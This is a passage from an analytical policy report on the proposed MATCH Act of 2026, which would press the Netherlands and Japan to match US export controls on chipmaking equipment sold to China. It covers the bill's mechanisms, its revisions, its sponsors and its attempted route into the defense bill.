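The indirect way is to restrict "the end-uses of essential components" that are already under US jurisdiction. For example, BIS could let Cymer, ASML's American subsidiary, send its lasers to the Netherlands on condition that ASML put none of them into machines for China. This might cause less legal dispute, because few governments question a country's right to control goods leaving its own factories. It would work best for parts that are hard to replace, but Japan's Gigaphoton makes lasers that compete with Cymer's. BIS would also have to track which laser went into which machine.

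US officials would find it harder to police the work of a foreign engineer. Under existing rules, a company can break US law by servicing a machine it knows was exported illegally. The MATCH Act would extend the restriction to machines that covered facilities had bought legally. ChinaTalk writes that if ASML or Tokyo Electron kept servicing restricted machines, the United States could in theory fine them, seize assets or cut them off from American technology. A full cutoff would also hurt the American and Taiwanese chipmakers that depend on ASML, so fines seem more likely.

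### A Dutch machine with few American parts

Suppose that ASML sells a DUV immersion machine for $60 million and that the machine contains $3 million of controlled American parts (both figures are invented). The American share is 5 percent, too small to bring the machine under US rules at the usual de minimis threshold of 25 percent. Bits&Chips (2023), a Dutch technology magazine, reported that ASML's machines had stayed outside US control for this reason until BIS changed its rules in October 2023.

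The MATCH Act would lower the threshold to zero. The $3 million of parts would then make the machine an applicable item, and so would a single controlled sensor worth $300.

ASML might respond by replacing every American part, which would reduce the American share to zero. But the machine's control system would still contain chips. Even if those chips were made in Taiwan, the bill would presume that they depended on American technology, so the redesigned machine would still be an applicable item.

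The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a similar presumption in December 2024, after supply-chain data showed that chip factories commonly use American equipment. BIS treats a chip inside a foreign machine as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping. In principle, the exporter can show that the presumption is wrong. The word "presumptively" in the MATCH Act seems to allow this too, but the bill provides no procedure for it. The exporter would need to find a chip made without American software or equipment at any stage, which very few factories could supply.

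ASML could still send a machine that meets this definition to an ordinary fab in Germany, because the bill's restrictions depend on the destination. If the buyer were a Chinese-owned fab, the Dutch choice would determine only which government refused the license. BIS would refuse it if the Netherlands were on the list, and the Dutch government would refuse it if the Netherlands had matching controls.

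### The waiver and an illustrative calendar

The agencies could extend the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy would both have to agree. BIS and the State Department would have to certify that the delay was in the national security interest, even though China might use it to stockpile equipment. They would also have to certify that at least one allied government was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" toward controls, as fast as its laws allowed. A report to Congress would have to give the reasons for the delay and describe what the agencies had done to prevent stockpiling.

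To qualify for the waiver, an ally must be working toward controls "fully aligned with, or more stringent than" the American ones. That sounds stricter than the certification standard of having the same practical effect. A government planning its own equivalent system might therefore qualify for certification but have trouble getting more time. The waiver is generous in another way, because progress by one country seems to be enough to extend the deadline for all of them. The waiver might also postpone the regulations on American suppliers, which the same part of the bill requires within 150 days.

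The table shows how the introduced text would work if the president signed it on December 20, 2026. The date is only an illustration.

| Date | Days after enactment | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| December 20, 2026 | 0 | Talks with allied governments begin |
| February 18, 2027 | 60 | Congress receives the list of covered equipment and facilities |
| March 20, 2027 | 90 | The agencies brief Congress on the talks |
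| May 19, 2027 | 150 | Regulations on American suppliers come due, and the agencies certify matching controls or list the countries without them |
| June 18, 2027 | 180 | The first annual report comes due |
| August 17, 2027 | 240 | The extended deadline expires, if the agencies use the full waiver |
| December 20, 2031 | Five years | The act expires |

The bill sets no date for the further regulations on listed countries, but the annual report comes closest to a deadline. The agencies must certify in it that every export of covered equipment to a country of concern, and all exports and servicing for covered facilities, require an American or allied license under a policy of denial. They could not truthfully certify this on June 18 if a listed country's exports were still uncontrolled.

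The waiver doesn't change when the report is due. If the agencies used all 90 extra days, they would have to certify, two months before the allies' extended deadline, that the controls existed. The drafters probably overlooked the conflict.

### Lifting and restoring controls

A listed country could still adopt matching controls later. BIS and the State Department "may" then end or modify the US restrictions on its exports after notifying Congress, but they would not have to. This makes late compliance less attractive, because a government could accept the political consequences of new controls while its companies remained subject to US licensing.

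If that country then suspended, revoked or materially weakened its controls, the agencies would have to restore the American restrictions within 60 days of concluding that it had done so, but they would have no deadline for reaching that conclusion. The clause also applies only if the United States had imposed restrictions and then eased them, so it would not cover a country that adopted matching controls before day 150 and dropped them a year later. BIS could still act under its general powers, but the MATCH Act would not clearly require it to.

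The act would expire after five years. The bill preserves any "action, proceeding, or obligation" that began before then, but doesn't specify whether regulations would remain in force. BIS could probably keep most of them under its existing authority, but it would also be free to relax them.

### Limits on court review

The bill adopts a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind US export controls. The provision exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to seek public comment on new rules and lets people challenge agency decisions in court. BIS sometimes asks for comments anyway. For the December 2024 package, it did so only after the rules had taken effect.

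If the agencies decided that Dutch controls were inadequate, ASML could not use that law to argue in an American court that the decision was arbitrary. ASML might still claim that the agencies had violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers, which is usually harder to prove.

The exemption would also protect the agencies if they failed to act. Courts can ordinarily order an agency to take action it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed, but under the MATCH Act an American equipment maker could not use that law to force BIS to restrict a Dutch competitor. Congress would have to do most of the supervision. The president would have to notify the same two committees before changing export rules and explain the reasons.

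### Whether a deadline would make the threat credible

BIS could apply the foreign direct product rule to Dutch and Japanese equipment without a new law. But the two governments have reason to doubt American threats to do so, because carrying them out would damage relations with friendly countries. Supporters of the MATCH Act want Congress to remove that doubt by writing a deadline, and the consequence of missing it, into law. The Foundation for American Innovation calls the result "a credible commitment" that would push allies to act. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), which also supports the bill, argues that a firm deadline would make allies choose between tightening their own controls and facing the consequences.

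The reasoning is sound if the allies believe that the agencies would carry out the law. In that case, the Dutch government could no longer protect ASML's Chinese sales by delaying, and could only choose whether to run the licensing system itself or leave it to Washington.

In September 2024 the Dutch government made a similar change on a smaller scale when it took over licensing of the NXT:1970i and 1980i from BIS. ASML (2024) described the change as in line with US regulations. The Dutch government only had to require a license then, but under the MATCH Act it would also have to refuse every application for a Chinese-owned fab.

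The Dutch requirement came more than ten months after BIS claimed control over some sales of the two machines. The Foundation for American Innovation counts nine to eleven months between the American controls of October 2022 and the allied ones of 2023. The MATCH Act allows 150 days, or about eight months with the waiver. The earlier timelines suggest that 150 days would be tight, especially for controls that go much further, although governments might move faster under a legal deadline, which the earlier talks lacked. CSIS says that BIS has lost experts who negotiated earlier agreements and has sharply reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments.

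The agencies would also keep enough discretion to weaken the threat. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute could accept modest Dutch and Japanese measures as having the same practical effect, or list the two countries and then delay the regulations. The agencies answer to the White House, and Benson and Linafelter wrote in 2026 that the bill conflicted with its position on export controls because the administration was trying to keep economic relations with China calm.

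Delay at that stage could leave American companies worse off than before, because the regulations on their sales have a firm deadline and those on listed countries don't. If BIS met only the firm deadline, Applied Materials and Lam Research would lose Chinese customers while Tokyo Electron could keep selling to them. The Foundation for American Innovation warns of a similar outcome when allies adopt controls later than the United States. The American companies would have good reason to complain to Congress, which could compare the agencies' certifications with what ASML and Tokyo Electron report about their sales in China. The bill would thus make inaction more visible and politically riskier, but it would not make the threat automatic.

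Even a fully credible threat might not persuade an ally to act first. If the Dutch government banned the sales itself, China would hold it responsible along with Washington. If it waited for the United States to impose the ban, ASML would lose the same sales, but Dutch ministers could tell both Beijing and their own voters that they had opposed it. Their opposition might not protect the Netherlands, since Benson and Linafelter expect China to retaliate against European companies as well as American ones. CEPA's *The MATCH Act and Multilateral Cooperation* argues that the bill needs allies who share a view of security problems, and that Europe's main concern is Russia. *Roundup* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that the Dutch trade minister told parliament in November 2026 that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its policies.

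## How the text was narrowed between April and July 2026

Baumgartner revised the House bill in April and again in June. His revisions gave allies more time, shortened the list of machines and left fewer Chinese sites under the strictest restrictions, but kept the limit on selling DUV immersion machines to any Chinese-owned fab. The Senate bill stayed much closer to the original.

The table compares four texts: the House bill Baumgartner introduced on April 2; the Senate bill of April 13 (S. 4281); the substitute Baumgartner offered in the House, dated April 20; and his proposed addition to the House defense bill, dated June 16 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

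| | House bill | Senate bill | April substitute | June amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Export licenses | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing licenses | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | No clear policy | No clear policy |
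| DUV immersion machines | All | All | All | All |
| Cryogenic etching machines | Named | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Entry 3B993 | All, by presumption | All, by presumption | Lithography only | Lithography only |
| Chinese chipmakers singled out | Five | Five | Three | Three |
| Their research and joint-venture partners | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Expiry | Five years | None | Five years | Five years |

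The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records that the committee used the substitute as its base text on April 22. The committee then adopted a further Baumgartner amendment by voice vote before approving the bill 36 to 8, so the approved bill differed from the April 20 text.

### What was different about the Senate bill

The House bill would lapse after five years, while the Senate bill would remain in force until Congress repealed it.

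The Senate bill also sets a numerical threshold for Chinese competition. Under the House bill, the test is whether a country of concern makes a machine "in high volume", a phrase the bill doesn't define. The Senate version instead requires a judgment about whether production could meet 75 percent of current demand from all countries of concern, which in practice means Chinese demand. If those countries need 200 etching machines of one type a year and Chinese companies could make 120 equally good ones, that would meet 60 percent of demand, and the foreign machine would still be covered. Chinese companies would reach the threshold at 150 machines.

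Advanced chipmakers based outside China must also judge the Chinese machine at least as good as the market leader's for high-volume production, after weighing cost, speed, reliability and precision. Few Chinese products are likely to pass both tests soon, since Chinese suppliers held only a small share of their home market in 2023.

The Senate bill names five Chinese chipmakers in its nonbinding opening, and the House bill singles out the same five. The Senate bill leaves out the ten equipment makers that the House opening lists, though its definition of a covered facility still includes every Chinese equipment maker. It drops the words "ever has been", so a fab would no longer be covered just because SMIC once owned it. It keeps the clause on research partners and joint ventures.

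The bill's "positive incentives" for allies are equally modest, with no money or trade concessions. They appear in the nonbinding opening, and the agencies would have to assess them in their 90-day briefing to Congress. The House version already included a request for an assessment of incentives.

The Senate's certification rules could matter more. Before the United States imposed controls on an ally's exports, the agencies would have to certify that diplomacy had failed and that further delay would materially undermine national security. An administration could stall the process by declining to make the second finding, although the bill would still require it to certify one outcome or the other for each country.

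The Senate bill also omits the House provision that exempts the agencies' decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so companies might have more grounds to challenge those decisions in court. The Commerce Department could still claim an exemption for any rules it issued under the 2018 export control law.

### The industry's objections

Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported on April 16 that Baumgartner was offering a narrower version. It dropped many of the original restrictions, including the countrywide limit on cryogenic etching machines, which Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make. It kept the countrywide limit on DUV immersion machines and would still prevent foreign companies from selling to CXMT, YMTC and SMIC for facilities that Washington had barred from using American tools.

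The original bill had upset equipment makers in the United States and abroad. One expert told Freifeld that it had become a "runaway train" because it added new countrywide and company-based restrictions as well as making allies match American ones. Manufacturers argued that restrictions reduce exports and hurt sales. Freifeld did not attribute these objections to particular companies, and ASML declined to comment. ASML had a stake in the bill because system sales to China made up 19 percent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Considers Softening Proposed China Chip Tool Bill* (2026). The share had been 36 percent in the previous quarter.

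American equipment makers had long complained that foreign competitors faced looser rules, so they stood to gain from a bill that only brought allies up to the American level. But the April 2 bill would also have ended sales they could still make.

Two new clauses in the House substitute address that concern. One forbids the Commerce Department from using the waiver in a way that harms American companies' technology leadership relative to allied companies. Under the other, nothing in the act directs the agencies to impose "unilateral controls" that an ally's controls do not match in practical effect. The clauses suggest that Baumgartner listened to American suppliers, though they do not show which companies persuaded him.

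The clause on unilateral controls is hard to reconcile with the rest of the substitute, which still requires regulations on American equipment by day 240 regardless of what allies have done. An administration could cite the clause to delay those regulations until the Netherlands and Japan acted. That would protect Lam Research from losing Chinese customers to Tokyo Electron, but it could also leave both companies free to sell to those customers.

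### Whether the cut to cryogenic etching mattered

Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* goes too far in calling the change "somewhat cosmetic" on the grounds that export controls already kept these machines from Chinese chipmakers. The existing rules restrict the machines when they are going to fabs that make advanced-node chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* explains. A fab making older chips could still buy one, as the first article also acknowledges.

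The original bill would have closed that route. It would also have stopped Tokyo Electron, whose sales mostly fall under Japanese law. Dropping cryogenic etching from the list therefore leaves part of the sponsors' "Entity-Based Gaps" open. In his April summary of the bill, Congressman Michael Baumgartner named only two types of machine as part of the countrywide ban, and cryogenic etching tools were one of them.

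Still, dropping the countrywide limit on cryogenic etching machines may have little practical effect, because their main users are makers of NAND flash memory and the substitute continues to single out YMTC, China's largest NAND maker. The agencies could also restore the limit themselves, since the substitute removes these machines from the minimum list but doesn't exempt them. They would be covered if officials found that no Chinese company made comparable machines in high volume.

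The second Tom's Hardware article reported that the revised bill kept the 150-day deadline and all five named Chinese companies, but the April 20 substitute contradicts both claims.

### A larger cut to the equipment list

The substitute calls covered equipment "key chokepoint semiconductor manufacturing equipment". Its minimum list no longer names any type of machine and relies mostly on entries in the US export rules.

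The most important change concerns entry 3B993, the class of machines useful for both advanced and older chips. The original bill presumptively covered the whole class, but the substitute keeps only the lithography part. It also directs officials to ignore that part's overlay limits, so every DUV immersion machine, including the NXT:1980i, stays on the list.

The narrowed text no longer covers the rest of the class, including inspection instruments and wafer-heating machines. An unlisted Chinese maker of older chips could keep buying this equipment unless the agencies decided to cover it.

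The substitute is stricter in two ways. The original bill let the agencies remove items in entries 3B001 and 3B002, which contain many advanced production and testing machines, if Chinese companies could match them. The substitute covers both entries without that exception. It also adds equipment that any allied supplier country already restricts under a presumption of denial, even if the United States does not.

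For machines outside the minimum list, the substitute no longer ties the comparison with Chinese machines to the date of enactment. If a Chinese company began making a comparable etching machine in high volume two years after enactment, the agencies could stop covering the foreign one.

### Fewer Chinese sites

The substitute also renames covered facilities "key semiconductor manufacturing facilities" and shortens the list. Sites in China that make advanced-node chips remain covered, with the same exemption for existing foreign-owned fabs. The list no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, so their sites would be covered only if they made advanced-node chips or fell under another part of the definition. Existing US restrictions on Huawei would continue.

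The substitute adds a condition that SMIC, CXMT and YMTC were already under US restrictions on January 1, 2026. The wording doesn't make clear whether this condition applies to each company as a whole or to each site. Freifeld described the draft as applying to facilities already barred from American tools. On that reading, any sites that US rules had left unrestricted would remain so. If the condition applies to the company, a single restriction could bring all its sites under the bill.

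The substitute drops the broad clause on affiliates and partners, so a fab would no longer risk losing nearly all its foreign supplies because of a research agreement with Hua Hong or NAURA. It also no longer covers sites that manufacture at the direction of a targeted company. These changes remove the original bill's strangest results, but they also remove a tool against Huawei-linked companies such as SwaySure and SiEn. If such a company made older chips, officials would need other powers to stop its purchases.

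Chinese equipment makers got little relief. The substitute still covers the sites of all China-based producers and manufacturers of chipmaking equipment, but no longer those of companies that only develop it. NAURA and SMEE would therefore have trouble importing anything that US rules cover or could cover, including parts for the machines they build. Over time this could matter more than the loss of a few finished machines, because it would also slow the development of Chinese alternatives to foreign equipment.

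### Licenses, servicing and the new calendar

Under the House substitute's presumption of denial, officials could approve an export application with a strong enough case, which the original policy of denial ruled out. The substitute also requires a license for servicing, but the standard for judging those applications is unclear. The agencies would have to certify each year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". This could mean the presumption of denial for exports, which appears just before that phrase, or it could mean that American and allied officials must use the same standard as each other. Freifeld reported only that servicing applications would no longer face a policy of denial.

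The one absolute ban left in the text applies if an ally misses the deadline. The United States would then have to prohibit exports of all applicable items from that country to covered facilities. An ally that acted in time could use a presumption of denial and approve some sales itself. Dutch officials could therefore keep some discretion by adopting controls first, an incentive the original bill did not give them.

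The substitute also spells out more ways to reach foreign suppliers, such as removing the exemptions that allied countries have under current US rules and clarifying the existing ban on dealing in illegally exported goods. When BIS imposed controls, it would send letters to the heads of foreign equipment companies explaining their obligations and the penalties for violations.

If the president signed the substitute on December 20, 2026, allies would have until August 17, 2027 to adopt matching controls, or until October 16 with the full extension. Under the original text, August 17 would have been the last possible date. The extra time would make it easier for allied governments to write new rules but give Chinese fabs longer to stockpile machines.

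The new calendar worsened a conflict between deadlines that, under the original text, arose only if the agencies used the waiver. The first annual report would still be due after 180 days, on June 18, and would have to certify that all covered exports needed a license under a presumption of denial. Even the regulations on American equipment would not be due until two months later.

### The review of chokepoint components

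The April substitute introduced a review of particular components, and the June amendment repeated the list:

- Electrostatic chucks, which use electric force to hold a wafer in place.
- Deep ultraviolet light sources and lasers, such as those that Cymer and Gigaphoton make for lithography machines.
- Radio frequency power generators, which supply the energy that turns gas into the charged form used in etching and deposition.
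- Impedance matching networks, which adjust the electrical circuit so that the power goes into the gas and doesn't reflect back to the generator.
- Optics, such as the lenses Zeiss makes for ASML.

The original bill already covered any component that passed the test of Chinese competition, but it required the agencies to send Congress only a list. The substitute instead requires a report with the analysis behind each finding, and it lets companies contribute information confidentially.

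The agencies could leave a named component unrestricted, but they would then have to explain their method and certify that the government "has no information indicating" that the component qualifies. Even one intelligence report to the contrary would make that hard to certify, so cautious officials might find it easier to restrict the component. The April text probably failed to create this duty because it cited the wrong paragraphs. The U.S. House's June amendment corrected the references.

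Countrywide controls would apply to any covered component. This would change little for Chinese equipment makers, because the bill already restricts nearly everything their sites import. The controls would matter more for fabs with no ties to the targeted companies, and for trading firms that might buy chucks or generators and resell them. For example, if the Chinese appliance-chip maker needed a new laser for its 1980i, the June text would require the agencies to justify any decision to leave such lasers off the list.

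### Changes in the June amendment

Most of the June amendment copies the April substitute, but the test of Chinese competition is different. Officials would compare Chinese products with those "sold by the United States and allied supplier countries", where the April text referred to the global market leader. The amendment doesn't specify which product to compare against if several companies sell one. If the leading etching machine processed 100 wafers an hour, a smaller Japanese competitor's processed 70, and a Chinese one processed 75, officials could call the Chinese machine comparable to the Japanese one and stop covering both non-Chinese machines. The new wording could therefore shorten the list, unless officials always chose the best product.

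The amendment also removes the clause that put equipment on the minimum list solely because it already required a license. Read literally, that clause could have covered almost all chipmaking equipment. A second correction clarifies that allies would have to restrict applicable items only when they were going to covered facilities.

Two other changes would make cooperation easier for allies. The agencies would have to consult them during the review, and could keep several documents confidential, including the annual report and any certification that all allies had complied. The confidentiality clause does not mention the list of countries that missed the deadline. Keeping the documents confidential would also make it harder for competitors and the public to check whether the controls worked.

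### The Senate defense bill in July

A July 15 news article, republished in *Tech* (2026) by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, cited unnamed sources who said the MATCH Act would go into the manager's amendment to the Senate defense bill. A manager's amendment is a package of changes put together by the senators in charge of a bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) also described reports that the three chip bills would be added.

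Neither account gives the wording of the MATCH provision. The July 15 article mentions one change to the AI Overwatch Act, the shortening of a ban on sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips from two years to 18 months, but gives only the MATCH Act's general aim of pushing allies to restrict equipment sales. Senators could have used S. 4281, the narrower House language or a new compromise, so the addition to the defense bill is not evidence that the Senate had accepted Baumgartner's cuts.

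S. 4281 would give allies 150 days, include cryogenic etching machines on its list and have no expiry date, while Baumgartner's June text would give allies 240 days and let officials approve some sales. The technology industry still opposed all three chip bills in July, though its lobbying differed from bill to bill, according to the article that Senator Jim Banks's office republished.

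## Support in both parties and the route into the defense bill, April to October 2026

The MATCH Act had sponsors from both parties in each chamber, and the sponsors tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. By October 2026, a House committee had approved the act and Senate Republicans had agreed to put a version in a package of defense amendments, but neither chamber had passed the act.

### Sponsors and cosponsors

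Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the House bill on April 2 with ten cosponsors, five from each party. The text published by the House lists the Republicans John Moolenaar, Rich McCormick, Bill Huizenga, Jefferson Shreve and Mike Lawler, and the Democrats John Mannion, Jared Golden, Josh Riley, Maggie Goodlander and Suhas Subramanyam.

By early June the bill had 19 Republican and 9 Democratic cosponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Republicans made up 14 of the 18 cosponsors who joined after the bill was introduced. Baumgartner and the cosponsors together made up less than 7 percent of the House.

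Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the Senate bill on April 13. His first cosponsors were Jim Risch, an Idaho Republican, and two Democrats, Andy Kim of New Jersey and Chuck Schumer of New York. By early June, five senators from each party backed the bill, according to *S. 4281*, a page by the legislation-tracking company Quiver Quantitative. The other six were Republicans Jim Banks, Tom Cotton and Mike Crapo and Democrats Chris Coons, Jeanne Shaheen and Elizabeth Warren.

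The bill had only a few Senate sponsors, but they were senior. Schumer leads the Senate Democrats, Risch chairs the Foreign Relations Committee, and Warren is the top Democrat on the Banking Committee, which received the bill. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, was not a sponsor, and his committee had taken no recorded action on the bill by early June.

### The committee vote of April 22

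The House bill moved faster. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 36 to 8, according to the committee's record, which doesn't name the eight opponents or give their reasons. Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed an amendment and withdrew it.

Other votes that day suggest that most members of both parties supported the bill. The committee voted 25 to 19 to approve a Republican's bill and 25 to 19 to reject a Democrat's amendment. Those look like party-line votes, with 25 Republicans on one side and 19 Democrats on the other. If the same 44 members voted on the MATCH Act, which eight members opposed, at least 17 Republicans and at least 11 Democrats supported it.

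Still, only two of the 22 bills the committee approved that day drew more opposition than the MATCH Act, and ten passed without a no vote. All 44 members voted for a separate bill on coordinating semiconductor supply chains with other countries, so the eight who opposed the MATCH Act presumably didn't object to cooperating with allies as such. They may have disliked the restrictions themselves or the threat to impose them on friendly countries.

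The same committee approved the two AI chip bills more easily. It voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act in January and 42 to 0 for the Chip Security Act in March, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank.

### Military power and AI

Supporters most often argue that the bill would protect the American lead in AI and military technology. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, but those restrictions will matter less if China can make equivalent chips at home. Kim made this argument in the sponsors' joint announcement, Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. He wants controls on both the chips and the means of producing them.

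The announcement also includes endorsements from outside experts. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, notes that chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China, the second largest Japanese export and the third largest American. He adds that China is exploiting gaps in the rules to buy "hundreds of billions of dollars worth of advanced tools". That figure looks too high unless it covers many years. The five largest suppliers' revenue from China was $38 billion in 2024, and that included services and equipment for ordinary chips.

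Chinese fabs already make chips, including 7 nm ones, on machines they own. The bill could make those machines harder to maintain and new ones harder to buy. That is a more modest effect than Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026): "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips".

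### Fairness to American toolmakers

Ricketts puts more weight on competition. He says the current arrangement "puts American companies last" because US rules on equipment are stricter than those of allies. Moolenaar also promises a "level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers", according to the technology news outlet MeriTalk.

Fairness alone does not favor tighter controls, because the United States could also put its companies on equal terms by relaxing its own rules. The fairness argument is stronger when combined with the security case, since an American restriction achieves little if a foreign supplier can make the same sale. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, connects the two in his endorsement, saying that looser rules for foreign suppliers undermine the purpose of the American ones.

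### Factory jobs

Some sponsors also tie the bill to local industry. Rep. Josh Riley, who represents part of upstate New York, said it would protect American jobs and help bring the next generation of manufacturing home, according to his office. *Representative John W. Mannion (NY-22) Announces Bipartisan MATCH Act*, from Mannion's office, presents the bill alongside his proposal to expand a tax credit for chip manufacturing.

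The likely reasoning is that if Chinese fabs can't expand, factories elsewhere will supply more of the world's chips. Micron, the American memory chipmaker, would be an obvious beneficiary because it competes with CXMT and YMTC, two of the companies the bill singles out. Micron is headquartered in Idaho, the home state of Risch and Crapo, and is building fabs near Syracuse, in Mannion's district.

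But toolmakers such as Applied Materials also employ Americans and would lose sales in China. Riley's statement includes no estimate of how many jobs the bill would create or eliminate, and the net effect could differ between a district with a chip factory and one with an equipment factory.

### Distrust of negotiations with Beijing

Many of the bill's Democratic supporters also want to limit what President Trump can offer China. BIS can loosen most export controls without asking Congress, so a president can offer to loosen them in trade talks. A statute would make that harder. Warren said in September that Congress should set AI export policy through legislation instead of leaving it to talks between the administration and China, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

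The MATCH Act would address only part of that concern. It would require restrictions on certain machines and companies, but the president's officials would still judge whether allied controls were good enough and, under the House committee's version, could approve some exports. Republican sponsors rarely criticize Trump directly. Ricketts and Moolenaar instead criticize China and uneven allied rules, so both parties can support the same text for different reasons.

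### Advocacy groups and the technology industry

National security groups were among the first to back the bill. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, endorsed it as a way to close the "allied gap" in export controls. A group that supports veterans in politics, With Honor Action, followed on June 11.

AI policy groups also supported the MATCH Act. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argued in the senators' announcement that controls on chipmaking equipment have been critical to the American lead in AI computing power. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, endorsed all three chip bills, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. It supported the MATCH Act on the grounds that a larger Chinese chip industry could cancel out the benefits of controlling chips.

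Much of the technology industry opposed the legislation. On September 3, several trade groups wrote to congressional leaders, led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google. They argued that the MATCH Act would undermine diplomacy and urged Congress to leave the Chip Security Act out of the defense bill. Roll Call, citing Axios, reported that the AI company Anthropic was a notable exception to the industry's lobbying.

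The diplomatic objection has some force, since the bill threatens to put friendly countries' companies under American licensing. Supporters reply that allies would get a chance to act first. Feldgoise calls it "prudent" to seek partnership before imposing controls abroad. Dmitri Alperovitch, chairman of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, another think tank, welcomes a chance to hold "our allies' feet to the fire". Supporters and critics disagree largely about whether allies would act without a deadline.

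The chip designers' interest in the MATCH Act is less clear than in the other two bills. Nvidia and AMD sell chips, not chipmaking equipment, and holding back Chinese fabs could protect them from Chinese competitors. They may be more worried about Chinese retaliation, or about Congress writing export rules that BIS now writes. Equipment makers had a more direct reason to object, because the bill would end some of their sales.

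### The administration's position before November

The administration had not publicly stated a view on any of the three bills by July 15, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news article republished by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks. Republican members could therefore support the bills without openly opposing the president, but they had no assurance that he would sign them.

The administration loosened some controls on chips while trying to stop smuggling. In May it licensed sales of Nvidia's older H200 processors to China. Those sales made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call.

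The administration made fewer changes on chipmaking equipment. The affiliates rule, which covers companies owned by listed companies, took effect in September 2025, but the administration suspended it for a year that November, after a trade deal with China. In 2025 BIS also withdrew the standing authorizations that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American equipment into their fabs in China, then gave both companies annual approvals for 2026.

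When Democrats attacked this record in September, White House spokesman Kush Desai said that Trump had put in place "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history" and accused Democrats of standing by while the Biden administration let critical technologies go abroad. Both claims are hard to reconcile with the controls on chipmaking equipment, because the main ones still in force dated from the Biden years.

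### Why sponsors chose the defense bill

Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than six decades, and few other bills are so likely to become law. As a separate bill, the MATCH Act would need floor time in both chambers and, in practice, 60 Senate votes to end debate. It would also have to clear or bypass the Banking Committee. Trump could then veto it without giving up anything else. If it were part of the defense bill, a veto would also block military programs he wants.

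Senators can use the manager's amendment to add many proposals to the defense bill at once, without debating and voting on each one separately.

The House and Senate normally pass different defense bills, and a small group of lawmakers then negotiates a final text, mostly in private. The drawback of this route is that the negotiators can drop a provision that only one chamber has passed, without a recorded vote on it.

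### The GAIN AI Act in 2025

That happened to the GAIN AI Act, a bill by Banks that would have made chipmakers fill American orders for advanced AI chips before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. Warren and Americans for Responsible Innovation supported it.

Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* reports that senators put the GAIN AI Act in a manager's package of "noncontroversial amendments". The Senate passed the whole defense bill by 77 to 20 in October 2025. The vote is weak evidence of support for the act itself, because senators were also voting on the military budget and hundreds of other provisions.

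The House had already passed its own defense bill in September, without the measure. Nvidia lobbied against the measure, and White House officials urged lawmakers to reject it. In December the negotiators left it out of the final text. They worked in private, so outsiders can't tell how much Nvidia or the White House influenced the decision.

Unlike the GAIN AI Act, the MATCH Act had won a House committee's approval by a wide margin. Its sponsors could improve its chances further by getting it into both chambers' defense bills, leaving negotiators to settle only the differences in wording.

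### The House defense bill

Baumgartner tried to do this in June. His amendment to the House defense bill was dated June 16, two days before the deadline for proposals. The House Rules Committee then had to decide which amendments members could offer on the floor.

The defense bill had an unusually difficult passage through the House, as the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026) shows. The House rejected the committee's first plan for debating the bill on June 30, by 224 votes to 198, and accepted a second plan on July 21 by only 214 to 211. It had passed the bill by July 23, when the House Republican Conference announced the result in *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026).

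The House probably never voted on Baumgartner's amendment. Both plans started from the text he wanted to change, and both let members offer only amendments the Rules Committee had cleared. The committee didn't clear three milder export control proposals. One would have required a report on whether chip controls were working, another would have extended the time limit for prosecuting violations to ten years, and the third would have rewarded whistleblowers. The Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the same three ideas in April with at most one vote against each, compared with eight against the MATCH Act.

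After the MATCH Act had reportedly entered the Senate package, American Compass and two other conservative groups asked House leaders to join their Senate colleagues and include it in the final defense bill. Their request also suggests that the House had not already passed the act, because the groups would otherwise have had less reason to word it that way.

### The Senate package and the September campaign

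In the Senate, Banks and Warren led the effort to add the three chip bills to the defense bill. News broke on July 14 that the manager's amendment would include all three. American Compass, a think tank, describes the MATCH text in that package as stronger than the one the House committee approved, but it was relying on reports of the package's contents and doesn't specify the differences. If it is right, the senators did not simply adopt Baumgartner's cuts.

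The same day, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the defense bill because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost. The Senate could not adopt the manager's amendment until it took up the bill. By late September, the bill was stalled until after the November elections.

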